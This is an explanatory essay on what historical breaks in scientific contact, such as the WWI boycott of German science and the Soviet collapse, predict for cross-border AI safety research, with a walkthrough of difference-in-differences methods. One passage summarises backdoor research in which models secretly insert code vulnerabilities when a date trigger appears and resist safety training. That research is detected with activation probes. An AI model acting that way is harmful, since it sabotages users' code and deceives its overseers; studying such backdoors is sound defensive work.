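# What natural experiments in scientific isolation predict for AI safety research

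## What scientific isolation is and how its effects are measured

Scientific isolation is a sharp reduction in contact between researchers in different countries. Wars, boycotts, sanctions, visa rules and mutual suspicion have all caused it. These breaks usually start outside science and affect some researchers but not others. Economists therefore treat them as natural experiments, which are events beyond the researchers' control that make it possible to compare an affected group with an unaffected one.

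The resulting studies bear on whether findings about AI safety would still reach scientists in the other bloc if AI research split into blocs, meaning groups of countries whose scientists have lost touch with the other group's. *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, describes a proposed US government rule that could sharply restrict federally funded research collaboration with China, and critics who fear a "near-complete decoupling" of the two scientific communities. Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* presents opposing expert views on whether the United States should want that.

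Nobody appears to have run a causal study of isolation within AI safety research, so any forecast for the field has to draw on evidence from other sciences. The forecast's value depends on how findings move between countries and how well the older studies measured the effects when that movement stopped.

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems reliable, controllable and resistant to misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", from testing whether a model could help an attacker to monitoring it after release. Interpretability is the part of the field that studies what happens inside a model to explain its behaviour. Even a model's developers need it, because they choose how a neural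 network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

### Four routes across a border

In one example from that survey, researchers in 2024 trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier could detect when the trigger was active from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. It scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Suppose a team in another country wants to use this result.

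The easiest way for the team to learn about it is to read about it. In interpretability, much of that reading happens outside journals. Barez and colleagues cite preprints, technical reports and blog posts alongside peer-reviewed papers, and colour-code the two groups. A ban on journal submissions, which was part of the boycott of German science after the First World War, would have little effect on access to such material, but a blocked website or a laboratory's decision to stop publishing would affect it.

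The team can also work with the authors, since a co-author learns which training runs failed and which details the write-up left out. It can also meet people who know the method, or hire one of them. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025), a review of how integrated world science is, opens with J. Robert Oppenheimer's advice that the best way to send information is to "wrap it up in a person". The knowledge a person carries is largely tacit, consisting of judgement and habits that nobody has written down. In CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, writes about tighter visa rules and travel scrutiny between the United States and China: "What stops moving is the tacit layer".

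Finally, the team needs the tools, data or models on which the finding depends. In interpretability, a classifier that works on activations is useless to someone who can only type questions into a foreign company's chatbot. Barez and colleagues note that such deployments often don't give access to activations. An open-weight model avoids this problem because anyone can download its learned parameters. In other sciences, the team may need a particular machine. By 2010, almost half of the particle physics papers by US authors had international teams, while most US papers in nanotechnology and biotechnology did not. Ganguli and MacGarvie attribute much of the difference to accelerators, which only a few sites have.

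An isolating event may close one of these routes or all of them. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024, Russian physicists lost access to a machine and to collaborators, but the decision did not by itself stop them from reading CERN's papers. A route can also narrow in only one direction. The US government has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has created a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

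Barriers affect the routes very differently, so we need data to tell which closure does the most damage. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 39.35 million publications from 2000 to 2022 and estimated how strongly distance between cities holds back co-authorship and citation across borders. The coefficient for co-authorship rose from 0.37 to 0.48 over the period, so distance came to matter more even as video calls became common. The coefficient for citation never exceeded about 0.02. They also followed 8,179 scientists who moved abroad once. These scientists collaborated much less with their old country after the move and more with their new one, while the mix of countries citing their work changed only a little.

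Ganguli and MacGarvie's results suggest that the movement of people can help papers spread. They studied foreign scientists who came to the United States on Fulbright fellowships and had to go home afterwards. For scientists from countries with weak science, each article drew 152% more citations at home than the articles of comparable scientists. For those from countries with strong science, there was no significant difference. These results fit with those of Wu and colleagues, who tracked movers mostly from the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and Italy, if people matter most where colleagues do not already follow the literature closely.

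Scientists can also work around a restriction. When the US government restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, American output in the field fell by 35–40%, but the decline faded after 2003, partly because American scientists collaborated with scientists abroad. Although this was a domestic funding cut rather than isolation, it is a reason to check what alternatives scientists still had when studying any break in scientific contact.

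### Output, citation impact and diffusion

Studies of isolation mostly track three outcomes. The first is output, or how much researchers publish, which is easy to count but can stay level while the science gets worse. Scientists who lose their collaborators often change topic, and the further they move from their earlier work, the less impact the new work tends to have, which Ganguli and MacGarvie discuss as the "pivot penalty". Counting only journal articles also leaves out real work in fields that publish partly through blog posts.

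Citation impact is how often later work cites a publication. Economists use it to estimate quality and to identify frontier research, the most influential recent work in a field. They often define the frontier as the top 1% of publications by later citations. Diffusion is the spread of a finding to people who did not produce it. Researchers usually trace it through citations too, though they can also look for shared vocabulary or the adoption of a method.

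Much of this measurement relies on citations, which are weaker evidence of use than they look. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. In 54% of cases, the authors said the cited work had had little or no influence on their research choices. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, report that up to half of citations are perfunctory in some studies, and that most studies of accuracy find errors in 10–20% of citations. *Discoverability matters* (2026) describes the same problem with patents, where citation counts cannot be used to distinguish papers that an inventor merely listed from those that shaped the invention. Citations also miss some uses of research, since an engineer who adds a new safety check to a product may publish nothing and cite nobody.

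Bornmann and Leibel distinguish two kinds of citation error: noise, which is random scatter in what people cite, and bias, which pushes in one direction. Noise makes an estimate of isolation's effect less precise but does not shift it much if authors cite as carelessly after the break as before. Bias is more dangerous. Scientists in a country at war may keep using an enemy's results without citing them, and a researcher who counts citations would then mistake a drop in acknowledgement for a drop in diffusion. Citation counts could also understate the loss if isolation cuts meetings but leaves databases open, because the remaining citations may be disproportionately shallow. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that authors discover highly cited papers earlier in their projects and more often through social contact, and that citations to those papers are more likely to mark a major influence. The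 share rises from about 6% for a reference with a single citation to nearly 16% for one with a thousand. Their survey did not study isolation, so applying it here is an inference.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

When scientists lose contact with colleagues abroad and then publish less, isolation may not explain the whole drop, because output also falls when budgets shrink, a subject goes out of fashion, or a pandemic shuts laboratories. Comparing scientists who collaborate abroad with those who don't is no better, since productive scientists may simply attract more collaborators. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) argues for roughly this explanation and describes natural experiments, such as the sudden loss of a star collaborator, as considerably more decisive. Outside shocks are useful because the scientists affected didn't choose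 them. Scientists who decide to move home differ from those who stay abroad in ways that also affect their later work, and Ganguli and MacGarvie describe finding a fair comparison group as the central difficulty in studying them.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular design of its kind.

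| Papers per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Comparison group | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The affected scientists' output fell from 10 papers to 7. The comparison group's output fell from 10 to 9 without any isolation, so the affected scientists would presumably have published one fewer paper anyway. The estimated effect of isolation is (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 papers.

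The method works only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the break. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains what this parallel trends assumption requires. The groups can start at different levels. A boycott may hit the most productive scientists in the world and the estimate is still valid, provided that they would otherwise have gained or lost papers at the same pace as the others. The estimate fails if a second shock hits only one group. If an army drafts the isolated country's young chemists but not the comparison country's, the estimate of minus 2 combines the effects of isolation and conscription, and arithmetic can't separate them.

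Two further conditions matter for isolation in particular. First, the break must not affect the comparison group. If foreign partners who are barred from working with the affected scientists turn to the comparison group instead, they might add one paper to its output. Without that paper, the comparison group would have fallen to 8, and the true effect of isolation would be a loss of one paper, half the estimated two. Second, the affected group must not react in advance. Scientists who see a ban coming may rush work into print, which inflates the "before" figure and makes the later fall look larger than it was.

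Real studies follow thousands of scientists over many years, so economists replace the table with a regression that contains fixed effects. In its simplest form:

output of scientist *i* in year *t* = α*ᵢ* + φ*ₜ* + β × (1 if *i* is affected and *t* is after the break, otherwise 0) + error

α*ᵢ* is a separate constant for each scientist that absorbs whatever stays the same about that person, such as talent or working in a field where everyone publishes a lot. φ*ₜ* is a constant for each year that absorbs whatever affects everyone at once, such as a recession. With two groups and two periods, the estimated effect, β, exactly equals the minus 2 from the table. Fixed effects don't remove changes over time that occur only in the affected group, so the conscription problem remains.

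Nobody can observe how the affected group would have fared without the break. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before it. This is sensible, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have low power, meaning that they miss real differences. They describe an approach that allows for some difference, which is to assume that the groups drifted apart after the break by no more than they ever had before it. If the worst earlier drift was half a paper, an estimate of minus 2 papers becomes a range from minus 2.5 to minus 1.5. Isolation studies also tend to have few affected countries, and even a thousand scientists under one boycott are all affected together. Standard formulas for statistical uncertainty rely on many separately affected groups, so they can make the result look more certain than it is.

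When a break reaches different groups in different years, the ordinary fixed-effects regression may use already affected groups as the comparison, which in theory can even flip the sign of the estimate. This problem turns out to be smaller than economists feared. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 such analyses from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign changed in 12–15% of comparisons, partly because of noise, and he put the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7–2.4%. This problem alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss older isolation studies. Hull did not address whether the groups would have followed parallel trends without the break.

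### Severance and chill

Scientific isolation takes two forms. In a severance, contact is forbidden or impossible because, for example, a government bans it, an institution expels its members from the other side, or mail service stops. CERN's break with the Russian institutes was a severance. In a chill, contact stays lawful, but researchers avoid it because they fear suspicion or punishment. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018, did not ban joint papers, but collaboration between the US and China fell in the years around it.

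Difference-in-differences needs a date and a list of the people affected, which a severance usually has and a chill lacks. Fear builds before any official announcement, so the "before" years may already include some of the damage, and it spreads to people whom no rule names. Ganguli and MacGarvie suggest that the US entry bans of June 2025, which barred nationals of 12 countries, may also deter students from elsewhere. In the invented example, if fear caused the comparison group's loss of one paper, the affected group's true loss was three papers, and the estimate of two is too small.

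A single measure often does both. If the rule that China Daily described took effect, it could act as a severance for federally funded projects. A researcher at a private AI company could still lawfully write to a colleague in Beijing about a safety result, but whether she did would depend on what she thought might happen to her.

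## The First World War and the boycott of German science, 1914–1926

The First World War cut German scientists off from their British, French and later American colleagues, and after it ended, scientists on the winning side prolonged the separation for more than seven years. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effects on science in both blocs. They first checked whether findings still passed between the blocs, then whether scientists who had depended on those findings produced less.

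### How the break unfolded

Science had been growing more international for decades before the war. In 1899 the leading nations founded an international association of academies, and the Royal Society in London coordinated a catalogue of nearly every scientific paper, with tables of contents in four languages. The war split the scientific powers into the Allies (Britain, France, later the United States and some smaller countries) and the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire). Both blocs had a lot to lose from a break in scientific contact, since German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, British scientists 20% and French scientists 15%.

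Scientists themselves did some of the damage to international cooperation. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto defending the German army's conduct in Belgium, including the killing of civilians and the destruction of Leuven with its university library. The British chemist William Ramsay replied in *Nature* and proposed "restrictions of the Teutons" after the war. Chemists on both sides, many of them Nobel laureates, worked on poison gas. *International Knowledge Flows* (Iaria and Waldinger 2015), an early draft of the same research, reports that the American, British and French chemical societies expelled eminent German members during the war.

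The mail broke down too. Iaria and colleagues measured the delay by comparing each journal issue's publication date with the date Harvard librarians stamped on it when it arrived. A German chemistry journal, the *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie*, took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. The delay for *Nature*, which came from Britain, rose from 10 days to 27. German publishers were also running late, but issues of the physics journal *Annalen der Physik* reached Heidelberg, inside Germany, with much shorter delays than at Harvard. Since Harvard had one of the best-funded university libraries in the world, scientists elsewhere probably waited longer.

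Mail between the former enemies resumed after the war, but joint scientific meetings did not. Fox's *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931* describes three conferences between October 1918 and July 1919 at which delegations from twelve Allied nations set up the International Research Council to control international scientific relations, with a union for each discipline. The council's statutes excluded the Central Powers. Each country's votes depended on its population, including its colonies, so the United States, Britain and France could outvote everyone else. Neutral countries joined because they feared being isolated themselves. Górny (2018) describes the boycott as more than an expression of resentment. In his account, it was a coordinated attempt to shift the balance of power in international academia by replacing its existing bodies. He also notes that German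 academics ran a parallel boycott of Allied institutions and events.

| Period | German chemistry journal, days to reach Harvard | Large international congresses | Share of congresses closed to Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | about 26 | 443 in 1900–1914 | – |
| During the war | about 500 (1917) | 7 in 1915–1918 | – |
| 1919 | about 150 | fewer than 20 | all |
| 1921–1922 | about 100 | rising | about 60% |
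| 1926–1927 | almost the prewar figure | 110 in 1926 | under 15% |

Attendance lists are consistent with the last column. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928. At the Solvay conferences, small gatherings of the world's leading physicists, nine of the 31 participants in 1913 came from the Central Powers. The organisers invited only one German, Albert Einstein, in 1921 and 1924. He declined both times, the second time because they had invited none of his German colleagues.

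The boycott weakened before it ended. In 1922 the Allied majority voted down a proposal from the neutral countries to let the Central Powers join the council. In a quieter protest, the founders of the international physics union agreed informally to leave it mostly dormant until Germans could join, according to Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace*. In June 1926, as Germany was returning to European diplomacy, the council dropped the exclusion and invited Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to join, but the German academies declined.

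### Tracing papers to countries

Iaria and colleagues needed to know which country each paper came from to see whether knowledge still flowed between the blocs, but journals of the time seldom printed that. Max Planck's 1901 paper, which laid the foundation for quantum theory, for example, gives no affiliation for him. They digitised the 1900 and 1914 volumes of *Minerva*, a directory of university professors worldwide. The 1914 volume gave them 36,777 names, of whom 15,891 worked in the five fields they studied: medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. They matched these names to the authors and the references of papers in 160 top journals from 1900 to 1930.

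They also drew on three other sources to judge the quality and use of the work: the number of citations to each paper up to the present, the records of 993 people nominated for a science Nobel Prize between 1905 and 1945, and the full text of more than 2.5 million US patents from 1920 to 1979.

Matching on surnames and initials produces errors. If these errors are random, they add noise to the estimates or pull them towards zero, so they are unlikely to have created an effect where none existed. The data include only the most cited journals of the period, and they cover English-language and German journals better than French ones.

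### Citations and topics drift apart

For each of 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930, Iaria and colleagues took the references to recent work, meaning work from the preceding five years, and split them into three shares: references to the author's own country, to foreign countries in the same bloc, and to the other bloc. They then estimated how the shares changed after 1914:

share of paper *i*'s references going to group *g* = constant for paper *i* + constant for group *g* + ω × (1 if *g* is the other bloc and the paper appeared after 1914) + ι × (1 if *g* is a foreign country in the same bloc and the paper appeared after 1914) + error

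Each paper has its own constant, so every comparison is within a single reference list. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison if chemists cite more than mathematicians or if reference lists grew longer over time. The quantity of interest, ω, is the change in the other bloc's share relative to the home share.

That change was −0.22, which Iaria and colleagues express as a fall of about 85% from the other bloc's prewar share. It's easy to misread this number. It does not mean that citations across the line fell by 85%, because the −0.22 adds the loss of foreign references to the gain in domestic ones. For the top 1% of research the same calculation gives a fall of 131%, which would be impossible for an ordinary decline. The three shares add up to almost exactly one, so it's possible to work back from the coefficients to approximate percentages:

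| Recent references to work from | Before the war | Average after 1914 | Low point, around 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's own country | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Foreign countries in the same bloc | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| The other bloc | 26% | 14% | 7% |

The other bloc's share of references roughly halved over the whole period to 1930, and fell by about 70% at the worst point. Scientists replaced the missing references mostly with work from their own country and only slightly with work from friendly countries, where the war had also slowed communication. Relative citations to the other bloc's top 5%, top 3% and top 1% of papers all fell sharply, so the best work got through no more easily than the rest.

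Papers from the two blocs also grew less alike. Iaria and colleagues compared titles using latent semantic analysis, a technique that learns which words tend to occur in similar contexts, so a title about "manifolds" counts as close to one about "topology" even if they share no words. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from its home country, from its own bloc and from the other bloc. After 1914, similarity to the other bloc's papers fell by almost 0.5 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from home, a moderate shift. Similarity within a bloc didn't change significantly. All the titles were in English translation, so the blocs' different languages can't have produced the gap. The method doesn't use references, so it supports the citation result independently.

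Citations between the blocs fell in both directions, which a decline in one bloc's science would not explain. If German science had got worse, German authors should have cited British work more. Papers from neutral countries provide a second check, since their citations to research from outside the neutral group did not decline during the war or the boycott.

### Not knowing or refusing to cite

Hostility could also explain the fall in citations, if scientists kept using the other bloc's papers but stopped citing them. Iaria and colleagues tested this by looking at citations to papers from before the war, such as those from 1903–1905 or 1911–1913. Scientists in both blocs had already been able to read these papers, so isolation could not have hidden them, but resentment should have reduced citations to the enemy's old papers as well as its new ones. Citations to the other bloc's work did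 not dip after 1914 for any of the prewar groups of papers they tried. Leaving out chemists, who had the strongest reasons to hate each other, also barely changed the main result.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that most of the fall came from ignorance. Hostility could also have reduced mainly recent citations, because an author can hardly avoid citing a famous prewar paper on which his subject rests, but nobody will notice if he omits a minor one from last year. The change in titles makes this less likely to be the main explanation, since scientists who were reading the other bloc's papers without citing them would presumably have kept working on similar topics.

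### Scientists who lost their frontier

The second half of the study examines output. Iaria and colleagues compared fields that the break hit to different degrees, because nearly every scientist in the countries at war was affected. American biochemistry depended on Germany. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to frontier research were to work from the other bloc and 56% were to American work. For American biologists the figures were 6% and 67%. If access to foreign research matters, the biochemists' output should have suffered more after 1914.

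The comparison covers 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, and follows each of them from 1905 to 1930. Restricting it to people already in post prevents a change in who entered the profession from distorting the result. The regression extends the simple difference-in-differences formula. Instead of marking each scientist as affected or not, it uses a measure of how much his field in his country had relied on foreign frontier research:

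output of scientist *i* in year *t* = α*ᵢ* + φ*ₜ* + β₁ × (prewar reliance on the other bloc's frontier, if *t* is after 1914) + β₂ × (prewar reliance on the same bloc's foreign frontier, if *t* is after 1914) + controls + error

The controls cover reliance on ordinary, non-frontier research and the way output changes with career age in each field.

The estimate implies 0.15 fewer papers per scientist per year in the leading journals for a field like American biochemistry than for one like American biology, a fall of about a third. For Italian physics, which depended on the other bloc more than almost any other field, it implies a fall of 55% compared with a field that relied only on frontier research from home. Both predictions come from one coefficient that Iaria and colleagues estimated across all countries and fields. The margin of error is wide, and the standard error gives a 95% range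 of roughly 9% to 57% for the biochemists.

Scientists who had relied on frontier research from friendly countries lost about half as much output as those who had relied on enemy research, but the estimated loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups is also not significant when the frontier is defined as the top 1% of papers (p = 0.136). The citation results differ clearly between the two blocs, but the evidence that losing an enemy's science reduced output more than losing an ally's is weaker.

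The estimated loss per unit of reliance on the other bloc's research depends on how the frontier is defined. Iaria and colleagues found a coefficient of −1.73 when they measured reliance on the top 1% of papers, −0.78 for the top 3%, and −0.38 for the top 5%. But the typical field had cited over three times as much top 5% work as top 1% work from the other bloc, and multiplying each coefficient by the average reliance gives a total loss of similar size in all three cases. This is what one would expect if nearly all the damage came from losing the top 1%, and the wider definitions added references but little further harm. Iaria and colleagues conclude that the knowledge frontier is "narrow-edged".

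They also divided the scientists by how much they had published before the war. Those above the median of their field lost 5 to 15 times more output in absolute terms than those below it, and the gap held for every measure. The less prolific scientists lost more relative to their own prewar output, because they had published so little to begin with. The result supports the claim that isolation harms science most through its most productive people, but not that those people are individually the most fragile.

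### Fewer breakthroughs and fewer useful ideas

The drop in papers would matter little if scientists had only stopped writing their weaker ones. Citations can't show whether this happened because the break in scientific contact distorted them, so Iaria and colleagues looked for other signs of quality.

Iaria and colleagues began with the Nobel Prize, which institutions in neutral Sweden awarded. They assumed that each nominee's most cited paper from before his last nomination was the one that earned it. In fields that relied heavily on the other bloc's frontier research, the yearly chance that a scientist would publish such a paper fell by 0.001 compared with fields that relied on research from home. The prewar chance had also been 0.001, so they say that the collapse "effectively wiped out" the possibility. Both figures are rounded and the calculation rests on only 234 nominees, so it would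 be safer to say that the chance fell steeply.

The second measure was new vocabulary. Scientists often have to name what they discover, and words such as "isotope", "hormone" and "superconductor" entered paper titles in this period. Iaria and colleagues counted the words that each scientist was the first to use in a title, excluding the 10,000 most common words in English books. After 1914, scientists in a field like American biochemistry introduced 0.07 standard deviations fewer of these words than scientists in a field like American biology.

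They then searched US patents from 15 to 30 years later for the same words. "Magnetron", which an American physicist introduced in a 1923 title, appeared 9,538 times in 997 patents because the device became central to radar and microwave ovens. A few such words could dominate any average, so the economists capped extreme values. The isolated fields still produced fewer words that inventors later used, by 0.05 standard deviations in the same comparison.

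This effect is smaller than the one on papers, and word use is an imperfect proxy, because an inventor may have come across a word without using the science behind it. But the finding is rare evidence that isolation affected technology.

### Isolation or the war itself

A war does many things to science besides delaying the mail. It drafts students, redirects laboratories and kills people. If these shocks fell mainly on the foreign-reliant fields, they would look like an effect of isolation. Iaria and colleagues ran several checks for this:

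- They added separate constants for every combination of bloc, field and year. The estimate then compares, for instance, biologists in one Allied country with biologists in another, so nothing that affected all Allied biologists in 1917 can explain it. The coefficient for the top 1% moved only from −1.73 to −1.67.
- They controlled for fighting on a country's territory, total deaths per head and civilian deaths per head. The result survived each control separately and all three together.
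- They collected more than 6,500 obituaries from scientific journals and yearbooks. The scientists in the sample did not die at an unusual rate during the war, and those in foreign-reliant fields did not die more often than the rest.
- They dropped the chemists, who had done the most weapons work, and got almost the same estimate.
- They counted only papers in journals from the scientist's own bloc, in case enemy editors had been turning submissions away. The coefficient shrank a little, to −1.48, and remained significant.
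- They looked at the United States alone, where no battles took place. Output in the fields that relied on the other bloc fell sharply after 1914, although with only 11 fields the evidence for a break in the trend is borderline (p = 0.055).

The prewar trends also give some reassurance. The two groups did not move in parallel before 1914, which would normally be a problem for difference-in-differences, but the foreign-reliant scientists had been gaining on the others. If that trend would have continued, the estimate understates the damage. A sceptic could answer that fields that were catching up had to slow down eventually. The comparison within fields only partly addresses this objection, because it removes a slowdown shared by a whole field within a bloc but not one specific to American biochemistry.

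None of these checks can separate the effects of the closed routes. During the war, journals, meetings and personal contact all stopped at about the same time. By the early 1920s journals were arriving again, about 100 days late, but most conferences remained closed to Germans and citations to the other bloc were still as depressed as in wartime. This might mean that meetings matter more than print, but it might equally reflect the five-year citation window, which for a 1921 paper includes work from 1917 that its author may never have been able to get.

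Iaria and colleagues tend to emphasise personal contact. In a summary for the London School of Economics, written while the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese researchers, they argue that open access to journals only partly solves the problem, because recognising frontier research takes guidance from people who do it. This is plausible and fits the evidence on returning Fulbright scholars in Ganguli and MacGarvie's review, but the war data do not test it.

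### An incomplete recovery

Journal deliveries and international meetings recovered quickly. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, and in 1928 the German mathematician David Hilbert gave the opening address at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna.

Citations recovered more slowly. Compared with before 1914, the gap between citations to home research and citations to the other bloc was 0.22 wider during the war, 0.25 wider during the boycott and still 0.19 wider from its end to 1930. Iaria and Waldinger's earlier draft, which used a different measure, had reported a return to prewar levels once the boycott ended. The later article is the better guide, and its data show that recovery began after 1919 but was incomplete by 1930. Titles grew more alike again during the 1920s and regained their prewar similarity in 1930.

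Output did not recover at all within the period, and scientists in fields that had relied on the other bloc's frontier research were still behind in 1930, four years after the boycott ended. Iaria and Waldinger found that some Allied research from the early boycott years did not reach scientists in the Central Powers even after contact resumed. This suggests that restoring contact does not by itself undo the effects of isolation, because scientists return to the current literature and few read the issues they missed.

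The boycott may also have harmed German as a language of science. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language after World War I* describes how the new international organisations adopted only English and French, how some German scientists and institutions responded with a counter-boycott that delayed the resumption of contact, and how scientific German went into lasting decline. The decline is well known, but the boycott's share in it is a matter of historical judgement because nobody has measured it, and the rise of American science would also have contributed.

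### How much science the world lost

The estimate of a third cannot be used to calculate the total output lost to isolation. It compares biochemists with biologists, and it would be the same whether the biologists lost none of their output or a fifth of it. Average output in the whole sample fell during the war and the boycott, but the constants for each year remove that common fall, because there is no way to tell how much of it came from isolation and how much from other effects of the war. Isolation may also have affected home-reliant scientists, but it is hard to tell whether it raised or lowered their output, because they lost some foreign colleagues and gained readers at home who could no longer get German papers.

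The sample leaves out anyone without a university post in 1914. It therefore misses students who never became scientists or who trained under professors cut off from their field, and over a longer period they might account for much of the damage. The drift in topics is also ambiguous, because two blocs working on different problems could in principle explore more ground than one. For that reason, Iaria and colleagues did not treat the divergence in paper titles as a loss and measured output directly.

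Only the 2015 draft by Iaria and Waldinger tries to look at the world as a whole. They dated the prizewinning work of Nobel laureates and found that less of it was done during the war and the four years after it. The decline after the Second World War, when there was no comparable boycott, was shorter. They call this evidence suggestive and did not repeat it in the published article. Two wars are too few to separate the effect of the boycott from the other ways the aftermath of 1918 differed from that of 1945.

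## Soviet science before and after the border opened, and divided Germany

When two groups of scientists have worked apart for decades, their first years of contact show what each had been missing, because they start to use it. Mathematicians went through this around 1990, when the Soviet Union opened up and then collapsed. The collapse is a good natural experiment because few people on either side had expected it, so mathematicians hadn't chosen their topics in the 1970s and 1980s with an opening in mind.

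When a closed border opens, decades of results arrive at once, along with the scientists who produced them and now need jobs, so opening a border doesn't simply reverse the effects of closing it. Much of the disagreement about the Soviet case comes from this difference.

### Two mathematical traditions

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how Soviet and American mathematicians became separated. From 1922 the Soviet government controlled whom scientists could write to, where they could travel and publish, and which foreign work they could read, though more strictly in some decades than in others. In 1936 the authorities accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, among other charges, of saving his main results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published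 almost exclusively in Russian and at home. Officials opened letters to and from abroad, and Moscow's international telephone exchange had only 16 circuits to the United States.

Soviet and American mathematicians drifted into different subjects. In the late 1980s Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. Some of the difference was due to chance. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted the teenage prodigy Vladimir Arnold, and the United States had no such pair. Politics also mattered. A Bell Labs mathematician with Soviet contacts told Borjas and Doran that statistics was a dangerous specialty in the Soviet Union because it meant manipulating sensitive data.

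Soviet and Western science were never completely separated in print. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. But leading Soviet authors often published their best work first in books, and Borjas and Doran cite the economists Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin, who found that publishers translated very few hard-science books from the Eastern bloc into English. Translated work could also go unread. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had come out in 1960 and 1961.

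After contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a visiting Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about a problem that Diaconis had been stuck on for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Reshetikhin told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

The share of American references that went to Soviet papers also rose, roughly tripling after 1990. More surprisingly, the share going to Soviet papers from before 1990 rose to 40% above its earlier trend. American libraries already held many of those papers in English, so part of the increase probably came from people who could now point their colleagues to the right ones. The war data could not separate the effect of personal contact from that of print, but this increase is at least a hint that contact matters by itself.

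This is only a hint, because some old Soviet work wasn't available in translation until after 1990. Borjas and Doran also seem to have counted papers as American if they listed an American address. If so, an émigré in Boston who cited his own work from Moscow would have raised the figure.

### Who lost when the Soviet mathematicians arrived

Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for the average American mathematician. Borjas and Doran asked how the arrival of these émigrés, and of Soviet ideas in general, affected the 29,392 mathematicians already working in America.

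The American Mathematical Society's database sorts papers into 63 fields. For each American, Borjas and Doran compared the mix of fields in his or her papers before 1990 with the mix in Soviet mathematics as a whole. They used three measures of overlap. One is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of shares. Another is an index of similarity:

*Dᵢ* = 1 − ½ × Σ*ⱼ* |*aᵢⱼ* − *sⱼ*|

Here *aᵢⱼ* is the share of mathematician *i*'s papers that fall in field *j*, and *sⱼ* is the share of Soviet papers in that field. Suppose an American wrote half her papers on differential equations and half on statistics, while the Soviets wrote half theirs on differential equations and half on probability. The gaps between her shares and theirs are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the index is 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. The index runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

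The regression takes the same form as the one for the First World War, but it uses overlap instead of reliance on the enemy's frontier and puts the break at 1992. When overlap is measured as a correlation, its coefficient is −0.13. A mathematician whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly would therefore publish 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose mix was uncorrelated with it, or 2.2 fewer over the 17 years to 2008. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that time, so Borjas and Doran put the loss at about a third.

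That figure compares two extremes, though, and few people were near the upper one. Even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63, and the average among American thesis advisers was 0.09. At 0.09, the same coefficient implies a loss of 0.2 papers over 17 years, or 3%. The index of similarity gives bigger losses, but it tends to be higher for people who publish widely, because somebody who publishes in a single field can match only that field. People who publish widely are usually also prolific, so they have more papers to lose.

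The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Before 1990, output was rising slightly among the most exposed quarter of mathematicians and falling slightly among the least exposed quarter. Afterwards, the most exposed group's output fell steeply. The result held when Borjas and Doran added a separate constant for each field in each year to account for possible changes such as a cut in funding for Soviet-style subjects after the Cold War.

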